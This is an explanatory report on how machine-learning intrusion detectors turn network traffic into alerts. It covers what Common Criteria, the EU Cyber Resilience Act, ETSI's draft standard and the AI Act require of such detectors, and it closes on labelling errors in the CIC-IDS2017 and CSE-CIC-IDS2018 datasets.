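# Certifying machine-learning intrusion detection systems: what evidence regulators and test beds can rely on

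## Learned intrusion detectors and what a certificate would claim

An intrusion detection system (IDS) monitors a network or a single computer and raises an alert when it detects signs of an attack or an attempted attack. Organisations run these systems because firewalls and passwords do not keep every attacker out. Older products compare the activity they observe with a list of attack patterns that people wrote. A learned detector instead uses a model trained on recorded data.

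Learned detectors are far more common in research than in practice. In *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection*, Dietz, Mühlhauser and colleagues (2024) described the systems in use as still largely based on hand-written patterns, and the adoption of machine learning as poor. A hesitant buyer has little evidence beyond the vendor's own figures. The usual remedy is certification, in which an authorised body formally states that a product meets certain requirements. What such a body could truthfully state about a learned detector depends on how the detector turns traffic into alerts.

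### From packets to an alert

Suppose an attacker tries to guess the password to a company's server over SSH, a protocol for logging in to a machine remotely. The attacker's program opens a connection, tries several passwords and disconnects. The data travels as packets, short blocks that each carry addresses in a header and, usually, some content. A sensor on the company's network copies the packets as they pass.

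The sensor first groups packets that belong together. Most systems do this using five header values: the two addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol. The open-source detector described in *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), intended for organisations with few resources, groups packets in both directions this way and computes statistics over a ten-second sliding window. The result is a flow, a summary of one exchange between two machines. For the password-guessing connection, the flow might show a duration of 8.2 seconds, 24 packets out, 22 packets back and an average gap of 0.18 seconds between packets.

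These numbers are the model's features. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) justifies using such features on the grounds that lopsided packet counts often indicate scanning or flooding, and that automated attacks differ in timing from human activity. The flow doesn't contain the passwords themselves, so the model has to infer an attack from features such as packet counts and timing.

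There is no standard set of features. *DeepWeave* (2026) uses 79 per flow, computed by CICFlowMeter, a program that many researchers use. ML Defender's models take 40, of which 12 are placeholders for values the system does not compute. If a vendor changes the time window or the program that builds the flows, the model receives different numbers from the same traffic. A test result therefore applies to the whole chain, not just the model.

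The model turns the features into a score. In a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, the score is roughly the share of trees that vote "attack", so a flow with 83 votes out of 100 scores 0.83. Someone then has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alert. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) ran each model on about 20,000 benign flows held out of its training and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceeded. If that threshold were 0.6, the SSH flow at 0.83 would raise an alert. An analyst then decides whether the alert is real, and *BARS* (2026) points out that false alarms cost money at this stage.

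### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

Older products use hand-written patterns called signatures. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) gives the example of a rule that looks for an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe". The rule fails if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". The institute retired a 2012 draft revision of the guide and has not replaced the original.

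A learned detector can avoid this brittleness in two ways. A supervised classifier trains on labeled examples of benign and malicious traffic and learns what separates them. An anomaly detector trains on normal activity and alerts when something departs from it. Scarfone and Mell describe a simple profile in which web traffic takes 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, so a much larger share triggers an alert. *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026) describes a more elaborate design that reads packet headers in sequence and keeps a running measure of how poorly the model predicts what comes next. It alerts when that measure passes a threshold, without waiting for a complete flow.

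Classifiers and anomaly detectors fail in different ways. A classifier depends on its labels and on which attacks its makers collected. An anomaly detector needs no attack examples, but it flags unusual activity, which may be harmless. For example, a maintenance job that moves large files once a month may never occur during training and will then look like an attack. Worse, if an intruder is already active during training, the detector learns the intruder's activity as normal. Many products combine several methods.

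Detectors also differ in where they collect data. A network-based IDS monitors traffic between machines, while a host-based IDS runs on one machine and can inspect its logs, processes and files. In the SSH example, a host-based IDS could read the failed logins directly from the server's log, whereas a network-based IDS would have only the packets. However, a single network-based IDS may cover hundreds of machines.

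### Counting errors

Suppose a tester measures a detector by feeding it 1,000 attack flows and 40,000 benign flows and counting the alerts at two thresholds. These numbers are invented.

| | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack flows with an alert | 900 | 970 |
| Attack flows without an alert | 100 | 30 |
| Benign flows with an alert | 400 | 2,000 |
| Benign flows without an alert | 39,600 | 38,000 |
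| Detection rate | 90% | 97% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 5% |

The detection rate is the share of attack samples that trigger an alert, here 900 out of 1,000 at the higher threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of benign samples that trigger an alert, here 400 out of 40,000. Each threshold gives a pair of rates, called an operating point.

Both columns describe the same model. Lowering the threshold catches 70 more attack flows and costs 1,600 more false alarms. Many organisations accept such a trade, according to Scarfone and Mell, because they would rather pay for analysts' time than miss an attack. What no one can have is the 97% from one column together with the 1% from the other, so a detection rate without its false-positive rate is close to meaningless. (The share of alerts that turn out to be false depends also on how rare attacks are in the traffic.)

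### What a certificate has to contain

In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) reduce a conventional certification scheme to a property, a target and a procedure for collecting evidence. A certification authority specifies all three, and an accredited laboratory then carries out the procedure on the target. If the evidence supports the property, the authority can award a certificate. The requirement may come from a law, a standard or a purchasing policy. In practice, the certificate must also tie the result to one product version and to the conditions of the assessment.

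An actual certificate is quite modest in scope. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the US part of Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2023) covers a Cisco intrusion prevention system, which can block attacks as well as report them. The certificate lists the software version (7.0), the laboratory (Gossamer Security Solutions), the date and two requirements documents. It disclaims any warranty or government endorsement.

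The evaluation methods in one of those two documents, NIAP's *PP-Module for Intrusion Prevention Systems (IPS)* (2021), show what kind of evidence lies behind the certificate. The evaluator creates a signature, sends traffic that should trigger it and checks that the product reacts. The evaluator then disables the signature and checks that the same traffic passes. For anomaly detection, the evaluator configures a baseline or a rule by hand and sends traffic that violates it. These checks can catch a rule that fails to fire, which is a serious defect, but they have yes-or-no answers and produce no detection rate. The module also excludes "profiling", in which a product learns its baseline from the network, as a learned anomaly detector does. NIAP has since published version 2.0 of the module, according to a 2026 newsletter from the consultancy Corsec.

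Learned models are harder to certify under the scheme than this one exclusion suggests. A laboratory can simply check whether a signature fires, but it can't test whether a model is "robust" until someone specifies how to produce the attack samples. Anisetti and colleagues therefore want the definition of the property to include the test method. They tried this on a malware detector, checking the training data, the training process and the finished model separately. The data passed because a search found no samples planted by an attacker. The process failed because the developers had used neither of the two hardening techniques that the property required. The model also failed because it detected none of the malware samples altered to escape it, and the property required it to detect more than 95%.

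The check on the finished model is the most informative of these to a buyer. Inspecting the training process can establish that developers used a technique, but not that it worked. Such an inspection may still explain a failure, which is how Anisetti and colleagues use it.

For a learned detector, "version" has to cover the trained model, the threshold and the program that computes the features. A vendor who retrains the model without changing the version number is shipping a different detector from the one the laboratory assessed.

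Machine-learning papers use the word "certified" in another sense, to describe a robustness guarantee, which is a mathematical statement that a model's output cannot change within a given region of inputs. Zaro, for example, drew a box around each attack flow by letting the 42 features that an attacker can influence move by up to a fixed amount, at most roughly a doubling for a typical feature. A flow counted as certified if a solver could prove that no point in the box would bring the score below the alert threshold. For the random forest, this held for at least 99.8% of the flows examined. That is a strong result, but it covers only one model and one box. It involves no authority, accredited laboratory or product, so a buyer who sees "certified robustness" in a brochure should not take it for a certificate.

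### Three claims that a buyer may confuse

*The product is itself secure.* Attackers can target an IDS like any other networked software. Scarfone and Mell advise administrators to harden every component, restrict access to it and protect its management traffic, for example by encryption. An assessor can check all this without testing the detector on any attacks, so a product could pass every check and still detect nothing.

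*The product detects stated attacks at a stated error rate under stated conditions.* Evidence for this claim would be a table of counts like the one above, with a description of the attacks, the benign traffic and the operating point. The conditions matter because networks differ in their users and layout. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) observe in *Network Intrusion Datasets* that the same attack with the same settings will probably leave different traces on two networks. An error rate measured in a university laboratory therefore may not hold in a hospital.

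*The product withstands a stated attacker.* This claim concerns evasion, in which an attacker alters malicious traffic so that the detector classifies it as benign while the attack still works. The SSH attacker might space out the guesses or pad the packets. A claim of resistance must state what the attacker knows about the detector, what the attacker can change and by how much. Without those limits the claim means little, because an attacker with unlimited freedom could imitate ordinary traffic perfectly.

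Evidence that a detector resists evasion cannot stand in for evidence that it detects new attacks. Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for unknown ones, and added a few tests with held-out attack families (whole types of attack removed from training) only as a sanity check. One neural network, an FT-Transformer, still detected 94.6% of known attacks under the strongest realistic alterations that Zaro tried, but on average only 22.8% of flows from held-out families. The false-positive rate was set to 1% in both cases.

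### Sommer and Paxson's argument about novel attacks

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson had given a reason to expect such failures in *Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper on why so few operators used learned detectors. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has seen before. A spam filter works because it trains on plenty of both spam and legitimate mail, and because tomorrow's spam looks much like today's. Novel attacks, by definition, provide no examples to learn from, so an anomaly detector treats whatever does not resemble its training data as suspect. That would be reasonable in a closed world, where the training data covered all benign behaviour. Network traffic is too varied for that, so new but harmless activity keeps setting off alarms.

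The standard advice had been more optimistic. Scarfone and Mell wrote that anomaly-based methods "can be very effective at detecting previously unknown threats", though they also warned of many false positives. Recent experiments mostly support Sommer and Paxson. Zaro trained two anomaly detectors on benign flows only and allowed them to flag 1% of benign traffic. The detectors caught on average 10.5% and 4.6% of attack flows, because benign traffic contains enough unusual flows to push the threshold above most attacks' scores. A random forest trained on other attack families caught 76.2% of flows from the family left out of its training. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a smaller test in which classifiers detected none of 159 flows from two held-out families.

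The 76.2% also shows that the argument has exceptions, because some unseen attacks resemble old ones. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines flood a target at once. Every classifier in Zaro's study caught all the flows from these attacks without having trained on any. Zaro thinks this is probably because ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which remained in the training data, look similar. But when Zaro held out the ordinary attacks instead, the two tree-based models caught about 98% of them and the two neural networks about 4%. Whether a new attack resembles an old one therefore depends on the model as well as the attack, and an assessor cannot determine it from a description of either.

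An attack can be "novel" in more than one sense. Vendors and researchers often speak of zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) reviewed documented incidents from the past 20 years and concluded that the novelty lay in the vulnerability and not in the attacker's behaviour. This conclusion partly reflects the data, since the two largest collections used include only exploited vulnerabilities. The distinction is still useful, because a classifier may easily catch an intruder who enters through an unknown flaw and then scans the network in the usual way, while a detector that is excellent at spotting strange behaviour may never detect the exploitation of the flaw.

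A certificate's claim about detection should therefore name the attacks in the test and indicate which of them the model had trained on. A high score on known attacks cannot support the claim "detects unknown attacks". Zaro's figures for XGBoost, the other tree-based model, would justify stating, for example, that at a threshold that flags about 1% of benign flows in this dataset, the model raises an alert on more than 99.9% of flows from the six attack families in its training data, and on about 10% of port-scan flows when port scans are left out of training.

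## What current laws and product standards require

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers the security of hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. From 11 December 2027, it will require most companies that sell an IDS in the EU to have an outside body assess the product first. The assessment concerns the product's own security, such as its logins and updates. The Act sets no minimum detection rate.

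### How the Cyber Resilience Act treats an IDS

Manufacturers assess most products themselves and then attach the CE marking, which declares that a product meets EU requirements. Annex III of the Act lists product types that need more scrutiny and divides them into two classes. Point 2 of Class II, the stricter class, covers firewalls and intrusion detection and prevention systems. They are listed because they perform functions "critical to the cybersecurity of other products, networks or services" (Article 7).

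The Act classifies products by their core functionality and does not distinguish between learned and signature-based detectors. For example, a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects and analyses logs from across an organisation, belongs to Class I. Adding a learned detector to a SIEM does not by itself move it into Class II.

A Class II manufacturer can choose between three routes:

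- A notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do these assessments, examines the design and a specimen of the product. The manufacturer then ensures that what it sells matches the approved type.
- A notified body assesses the manufacturer's full quality-assurance system.
- The manufacturer obtains a certificate under a European cybersecurity certification scheme, at an assurance level of at least "substantial".

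The third route depends on further legislation. The obvious candidate is the EUCC, the EU's scheme based on Common Criteria. At a July 2026 meeting of its expert group, the European Commission was still working out when an EUCC certificate would count as proof of conformity. Some participants asked what would happen if a certificate were withdrawn.

As an exception, manufacturers of open-source products may assess their own products, even in Class II, if they publish the technical documentation when the product goes on the market. A company that sold a detector like ML Defender could use this exception. Developers who publish such software without making money from it generally fall outside the Act.

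In the first route, the notified body reads the technical documentation, examines specimens and carries out or commissions tests. If the product passes, the body issues a certificate with its conclusions and any conditions on validity. It also writes an evaluation report, but under Annex VIII it may release the contents only with the manufacturer's agreement. A hospital choosing between two certified detectors may therefore not be able to see what the assessors tested.

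The duties begin in stages:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for authorising notified bodies |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2026 | Target date for having enough notified bodies |
| 11 December 2027 | All remaining duties, including conformity assessment |

The reporting duty also covers products placed on the market before 11 December 2027, but the other duties apply to those products only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. In July 2026 the European Commission issued non-binding guidance on what counts as a substantial modification (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). A manufacturer that breaches the main requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

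Annex I requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, have secure default settings, accept security updates, control access and limit their attack surface. The requirement closest to detection is to protect the availability of "essential and basic functions", including during denial-of-service attacks. An IDS that an attacker can knock offline would clearly fail this requirement, but one that keeps running while missing most attacks probably would not, because its function is still available even though it performs poorly.

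Annex I opens by requiring "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". This could be read to cover accuracy, but it gives an assessor no method or figure for judging it. The Act leaves such detail to standards.

### What the draft standard for IDS products covers

A harmonised standard turns the Act's general requirements into specific checks. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a product that follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. The relevant standard for non-industrial IDS products is EN 304 636, *Cybersecurity requirements for firewalls, intrusion detection and/or prevention systems* (2026), from ETSI, one of three European standards organisations.

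ETSI's draft uses the Commission's definition of an IDS as a product that monitors traffic inside a network for suspicious activity and identifies attempted, current or past intrusions. The definition includes host-based systems. The draft doesn't cover how well a product detects intrusions: "Detection accuracy rates, false positive thresholds, and signature effectiveness metrics are outside scope." It also doesn't specify how products should detect threats or classify traffic.

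The scope still includes the robustness of protocol parsers, the integrity of inspection and the management of vulnerabilities. A parser is the code that interprets incoming packets. Attackers can send it malformed packets, and if one crashes the parser, the IDS may stop monitoring. ETSI tells assessors to watch for parsing flaws, inputs that exhaust the signature engine, ways to bypass the rules, and attacks hidden by splitting or encoding traffic.

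The inspection requirements cover traffic that the product fails to examine. If traffic bypasses inspection, the product must generate a security event and increment a counter. It must also block traffic it cannot inspect, unless an administrator has deliberately allowed that traffic through. It is unclear how this second rule would work for a passive IDS, which only receives copies of packets. These rules would expose a detector that skips traffic when overloaded, but a detector that examines every flow would satisfy them even if it misjudged half of the flows.

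Clause 5 contains 86 numbered requirements, nine of which concern signature databases. None of the 86 mentions a learned model or requires the product to raise an alert on an attack. In clause 4, ETSI lists "machine learning analytics" among the functions that manufacturers add, along with threat intelligence and cloud management, and warns that each adds attack surface that needs security assessment and maintenance.

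The general requirements still partly protect a model. For example, the product must prevent unauthorised changes to its configuration and firmware, and ETSI counts inspection engines as part of the firmware. If an attacker could replace the model file with one that ignores a particular attack, the product would probably breach this requirement.

It is less clear whether a trained model counts as a signature database. ETSI defines one as a collection of "patterns, heuristics, and indicators" for detecting known threats, which fits a supervised classifier loosely and an anomaly detector badly. If a model does count, the product must check the integrity of every update and refuse to install a version older than the current one. The integrity check is just as sensible for models, but the ban on older versions could cause trouble. A vendor whose retrained model performs worse may want to restore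 the previous one quickly, and would have to reissue it under a new version number.

The draft's privacy rules also affect learned detectors. Products may process only the data they need, and customers must opt in before a product collects diagnostic data beyond its intended purpose. ETSI's examples of data beyond that purpose are long-term storage of full packet contents and analysis of individual devices' usage patterns. But an anomaly detector may need usage patterns to learn what is normal, and ETSI itself describes anomaly detection as building baselines of behaviour. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably argue that detection requires analysing these patterns. The manufacturer would find it harder to justify sending customers' traffic to its own servers for retraining without their consent.

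### From a requirement to a verdict

Clause 6 of ETSI's draft gives an assessment procedure for each requirement. Take requirement KEV-1-02, under which a product must contain no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market. Suppose a vendor submits version 4.2 of a learned detector with 180 software components, including a packet parser and a library that runs a random forest. (The product is invented.)

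The vendor supplies a unit in its factory default state, a description of its process for assessing vulnerabilities and a software bill of materials, which is a list of everything the software contains. The assessor then does three things:

1. Check that the list includes every component and third-party dependency, with a version identifier for each.
2. Look up each component in databases of known vulnerabilities.
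3. Check that the list is in a machine-readable format.

The product fails if its component list is incomplete or not machine-readable, or if any component has a known exploitable vulnerability. Otherwise it passes. For example, if a database lists an exploitable flaw in the detector's version of the packet parser, the detector fails until the vendor replaces the parser. The evidence on file consists of documents showing that the list is complete and properly formatted, and test results showing that no listed component has a known exploitable vulnerability.

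This check is useful, and two competent assessors should usually reach the same verdict. One weakness is that the list may be incomplete. In a note on the related requirement for a bill of materials, ETSI concedes that suppliers have no legal duty to give a full one to manufacturers that use their components.

The assessor also learns little about the model from this procedure. Vulnerability databases cover published software, so the assessor might find a flaw in the random-forest library but would not expect an entry for one vendor's trained trees. A product whose model misses 90% of port scans still passes. A separate check compares the version number in the bill of materials with the one the product reports. A vendor that shipped a retrained model under the old number could pass this check too, unless the assessor treated the model as a separate component.

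It is also unclear whether a model's blind spot is itself a vulnerability. The European Union defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. If attackers discovered that adding a 40-millisecond delay between packets hid their traffic from a particular detector, that would look like a weakness, and ETSI already treats evasion by splitting or encoding traffic as a class of vulnerability. But a parser that reassembles packets wrongly has a definite bug to fix, while every learned detector misses some attacks. If each miss were a vulnerability, no learned detector could ever meet the requirement.

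It would be sensible to count a method that reliably hides attacks as a vulnerability and to exclude ordinary misses, but neither the Act nor the draft makes this distinction. The distinction already affects manufacturers, because since September 2026 they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available.

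### The draft's status in December 2026

ETSI's text is still a draft. *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), an independent guide to the Act from cyberresilienceact.eu, states in its 11 November entry that the comment periods on all 17 of ETSI's product drafts had closed and the drafts were awaiting a formal vote. None had been cited in the Official Journal, so none gave a presumption of conformity.

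The original deadline for delivering product standards to the Commission was 30 October 2026. In July the Commission proposed moving it to 31 December, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). After delivery, the Commission must still assess each standard before the Official Journal can cite it.

On 18 November the standards bodies published the first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act. The standard covers general principles for managing cybersecurity over a product's life. The European Commission said in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* that the more detailed product standards were still to come.

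An IDS is a Class II product, so it needs third-party assessment with or without a harmonised standard. The notified body checks that the manufacturer has correctly applied the standard, if one has been cited. If the standard is late, the body has to decide whether the manufacturer's own solutions meet Annex I, which leaves more room for two bodies to disagree.

### Industrial products and antivirus software

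ETSI's draft excludes products for operational technology, the systems that run factories, power stations and other physical processes. A separate standard, prEN 50770-1, will cover firewalls and IDS products for those systems. The proposal for that standard, published in *Security for Operational Technologies* by the British standards body BSI, describes it as a selection of requirements from IEC 62443, an existing series of security standards for industrial control systems.

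The work is at an earlier stage than ETSI's. Its proposers had no target dates and prioritized amending EN IEC 62443-4-2, the part of the series on individual components. On 21 October 2025, Serbia's standards institute (ISS) listed the project at stage 10.99, the code for an approved new project (*Security for Operational Technologies*, 2025).

The source material gives little reason to expect a detection test. A summary in iTeh's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* lists seven groups of requirements for components, including user identification, system integrity, data confidentiality and the separation of networks. The contents list in *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), from the Greek standards body ELOT, includes individual requirements such as input validation, protection from malicious code and support for updates. The nearest group, "timely response to events",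 covers detecting and reporting security incidents, but it applies to industrial components in general. Logging failed logins on a programmable controller is quite different from analysing other machines' traffic, as an IDS does.

Antivirus software has its own draft standard, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), or EN 304 619. The draft must support the same Annex I requirements, so the Act gives ETSI no more reason to require a detection rate for antivirus software than for an IDS. Unlike an IDS, antivirus software is in Class I, so a manufacturer that fully applies a cited harmonised standard can assess itself. If that standard does not test detection, a product could reach the market without any outside body having examined its security or accuracy.

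The boundary between the two categories could matter for machine-learning products that run on individual computers, because many of them both watch for intrusions and quarantine malicious files. A vendor that can credibly describe malware removal as the core function may avoid assessment by a notified body.

### Common Criteria and the US module for intrusion prevention

Common Criteria evaluations do test whether a product reacts to attacks. US policy requires operators of national security systems to buy evaluated products, so vendors have a strong reason to get evaluated. An evaluation under NIAP's 2021 module for intrusion prevention systems starts from a base profile for network devices, which covers matters such as administrator logins, audit records and trusted updates, much like ETSI's draft. The module then adds tests of the detection functions.

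Some of these tests use named attacks, including packets with identical source and destination addresses, floods of ping messages, and port scans. A product that ignored every attack would fail these tests, but ignoring attacks would not breach any requirement in clause 5 of ETSI's draft.

For anomaly detection, an administrator can describe normal or abnormal traffic by volume, frequency or time of day, or by a threshold. An evaluator who writes the rule knows which traffic should trigger an alert. For example, the evaluator might define anything above 500 megabytes an hour from one server as abnormal, send 600 megabytes in an hour and check for an alert.

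A learned detector has no such rule to check. Its boundary between normal and abnormal comes from training data, and neither the vendor nor the evaluator can state it in a sentence. An evaluator could send one port scan and see an alert, but would learn almost nothing about how the detector handles other scans, which might differ in speed, order and target. The evaluator would need many labelled examples and a way to count errors. The 2021 module provides neither, although it lets a product define anomalies through automated as well as manual configuration.

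A buyer has to check which functions a certificate covers, because a product with both a hand-configured anomaly rule and a learned model might be certified only for the rule, while its brochure describes the model.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. If Article 15 applied to machine-learning intrusion detectors, vendors would have to publish much of the information that buyers now lack.

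The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements probably do not apply to most intrusion detection systems. A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity, but Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Recitals guide interpretation and are not binding like articles, but this one is clear. A water company's network IDS therefore falls outside the category, even though a missed attack could interrupt the supply.

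The word "solely" makes it unclear whether the exclusion covers some products. Some industrial anomaly detectors monitor sensor readings and flag both attacks and failing equipment. A product that warns operators about a dangerous rise in pressure, whatever the cause, does more than cybersecurity, so its vendor would have a much weaker claim to the exclusion.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that counts as high-risk under the AI Act can meet that law's cybersecurity requirement by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, provided that the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately. A manufacturer could not use conformity with ETSI's standard as evidence of accuracy. In July 2026, the European Commission's expert group was still discussing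 guidance on how the two laws fit together.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to critical-infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to postpone them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The duties do not apply to detectors intended only for cybersecurity.

### Guidance in the United States and Britain

Official guidance on AI in both countries is broader and voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls on organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far its results generalise beyond the conditions of its development. In its 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, the British government expects developers to test models as part of a security assessment before release.

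An assessor could use the American guidance to ask a vendor on which networks, other than the one that supplied the training data, it has measured the error rates. But neither document specifies the attacks, the traffic or an acceptable rate of false alarms, so two vendors could follow both and still publish figures that buyers could not compare.

### Should a product-security standard cover accuracy?

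ETSI has good reasons to leave accuracy out of the standard. Networks differ, so a detection rate measured in a laboratory may not hold on the buyer's network. Attacks also change. The Act normally requires manufacturers to support a product for at least five years, and a rate measured in the first year could be badly wrong by the fifth. If the standard set a pass mark, vendors would tune their products to the traffic it specified.

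Buyers also differ in how many false alarms they can handle. A bank with a large security team may accept a 5% false-positive rate to catch more attacks, while a small clinic with one technician can't. No single minimum detection rate would suit both. By contrast, every buyer benefits from a product with no default password, and an assessor can check for default passwords in an afternoon.

The case for assessing detection starts from the Act itself. IDS products are in Class II, which requires a stricter assessment, because other systems depend on them to detect intrusions, so it is odd for that assessment to leave detection out. Users also lack the information to choose products with adequate security, according to the Act's first recital, and a buyer who sees the CE marking on an IDS may well assume that someone has checked whether it detects intrusions.

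Most of the arguments for leaving accuracy out apply to a universal pass mark and are much weaker against a duty to disclose. A standard could require vendors to publish their detection and false-positive rates, along with the attacks, traffic, threshold and date of the test, without setting a minimum. The bank and the clinic could then each judge the trade-off for themselves. Article 15 of the AI Act already takes this approach for high-risk systems.

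Disclosure also has drawbacks. Vendors would choose flattering test data, and a reader unfamiliar with such figures might give a precise-looking number too much weight. A notified body would need the skill to check the figures, which is quite different from checking a list of software components. With the December 2027 deadline approaching and few standards finished, it is reasonable to argue for putting the basic security requirements in place first.

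On balance, it seems right that the first version of the standard sets no minimum detection rate, but it should probably have required detection rates to be reported. Article 5 of the Act lets member states add security requirements when they procure products for specific purposes, and recital 13 confirms that any public or private organisation may set stricter requirements for its own purchases. A hospital could therefore make a documented detection test a condition of sale today, without waiting for the standard to be revised.

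## Labelled test data and its errors

A hospital that requires an intrusion detection system to pass a detection test before purchase needs test traffic in which someone has already labelled the attacks. Labels in public datasets are often wrong, which makes the measured error rates wrong too.

Real networks are a poor source of test traffic because recordings contain private data and usually no one knows for certain what each flow was for. Goldschmidt and Chudá, who surveyed 89 public datasets, observe that even experts can struggle to verify labels and that attack detectors may give conflicting results. MAWIFlow, a dataset of real traffic from 2011 to 2021, lacks complete labels for privacy reasons, according to the review *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026). Most makers of public datasets therefore build a small network, attack it themselves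 and record the traffic.

### How a public dataset is made

The first widely used datasets of this kind came from evaluations that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 1998 and 1999. The KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, used a table of connection records made from part of the traffic. In 2000 John McHugh published a long critique of the evaluations, which objected, among other things, that no one had shown that the artificial traffic resembled real traffic. *ST-GAT* (2026) notes that the KDD table and its cleaned-up successor, NSL-KDD, also have redundant records, unrealistic proportions of attacks and no encrypted traffic.

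The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released CIC-IDS2017 to address such problems, and it became one of the most popular datasets in the field. The institute set up a victim network and a separate attacker network. Software agents, trained on records of real people's activity, browsed the web, transferred files and sent e-mail. Between 3 and 7 July 2017, the institute also ran common attacks, mostly with ready-made tools. On 4 July, for example, it used Patator to guess passwords for SSH and for the file-transfer protocol FTP.

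A recorder saved the packets, and CICFlowMeter grouped them into flows and computed about 80 features for each. The makers then labelled the flows by address and time, so any flow between an attacker and a victim during the SSH attack was labelled as an SSH attack, whatever it contained. The dataset has about 2.8 million flows in 15 classes, one of them benign.

### What went wrong in CIC-IDS2017

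In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) read the source code of CICFlowMeter and re-examined the recorded packets. They found mistakes at nearly every step of creating the dataset.

Some attacks in the dataset did not work. DoS Hulk is a tool for tying up a web server by making it hold connections open for about two minutes. The dataset's makers ran an outdated version that sends requests to close each connection, so the server does not hold them open. Hulk accounts for 41% of the attack flows in the dataset.

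The recording was also faulty. Lanvin and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, reported duplicated and out-of-order packets. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity*, counted roughly 2.6 million duplicates among 56.4 million packets, or 4.6%. A duplicate raises a flow's packet count and adds a false time gap between packets.

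The largest error arose when CICFlowMeter grouped packets into flows. Under TCP, which carries most web and login traffic, a connection normally closes once each side has sent a packet marked FIN, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The leftover packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label. These leftover flows make up 25.9% of the dataset. When Engelen and colleagues rejoined them to their connections, the SSH password-guessing class shrank from 5,898 flows to 2,988, so about half of the flows in that class had been only the ends of connections.

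The features contain impossible values too. Pekar and Jozsa found negative flow durations and missing entries.

Labelling by address and time put attack labels on some traffic that should not have them and missed some real attacks. In the botnet attack, the controller refused about two in three connections from infected computers, but the refused connections also carry the botnet label. Lanvin and colleagues found attacks that the dataset's makers had performed but not labelled. According to Pekar and Jozsa's comparison, Lanvin's release labels 64,185 of Thursday's flows as port scans, while the original and Engelen's release label none.

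Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, reported many further errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its larger successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They recreated the data and published the labelling rules, which they had to reverse-engineer. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 also includes a stray recording of the previous day's traffic, which users of Liu and colleagues' *CNS2022 Code* (2022) have to delete by hand.

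### How the scores changed

Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest on three quarters of the flows and tested it on the rest, before and after their corrections. They measured F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Attack class | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | 7,934 | 3,973 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
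| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

(Cross-site scripting plants malicious code in a web page, and SQL injection smuggles commands into a database query.)

Because of errors in the original data, the model learned to identify botnet traffic by the packets that abruptly end a refused connection. It was therefore recognising failed connections, and it missed more than half of the botnet flows. The last two rows deserve little weight because the corrected SQL injection class has only three test flows.

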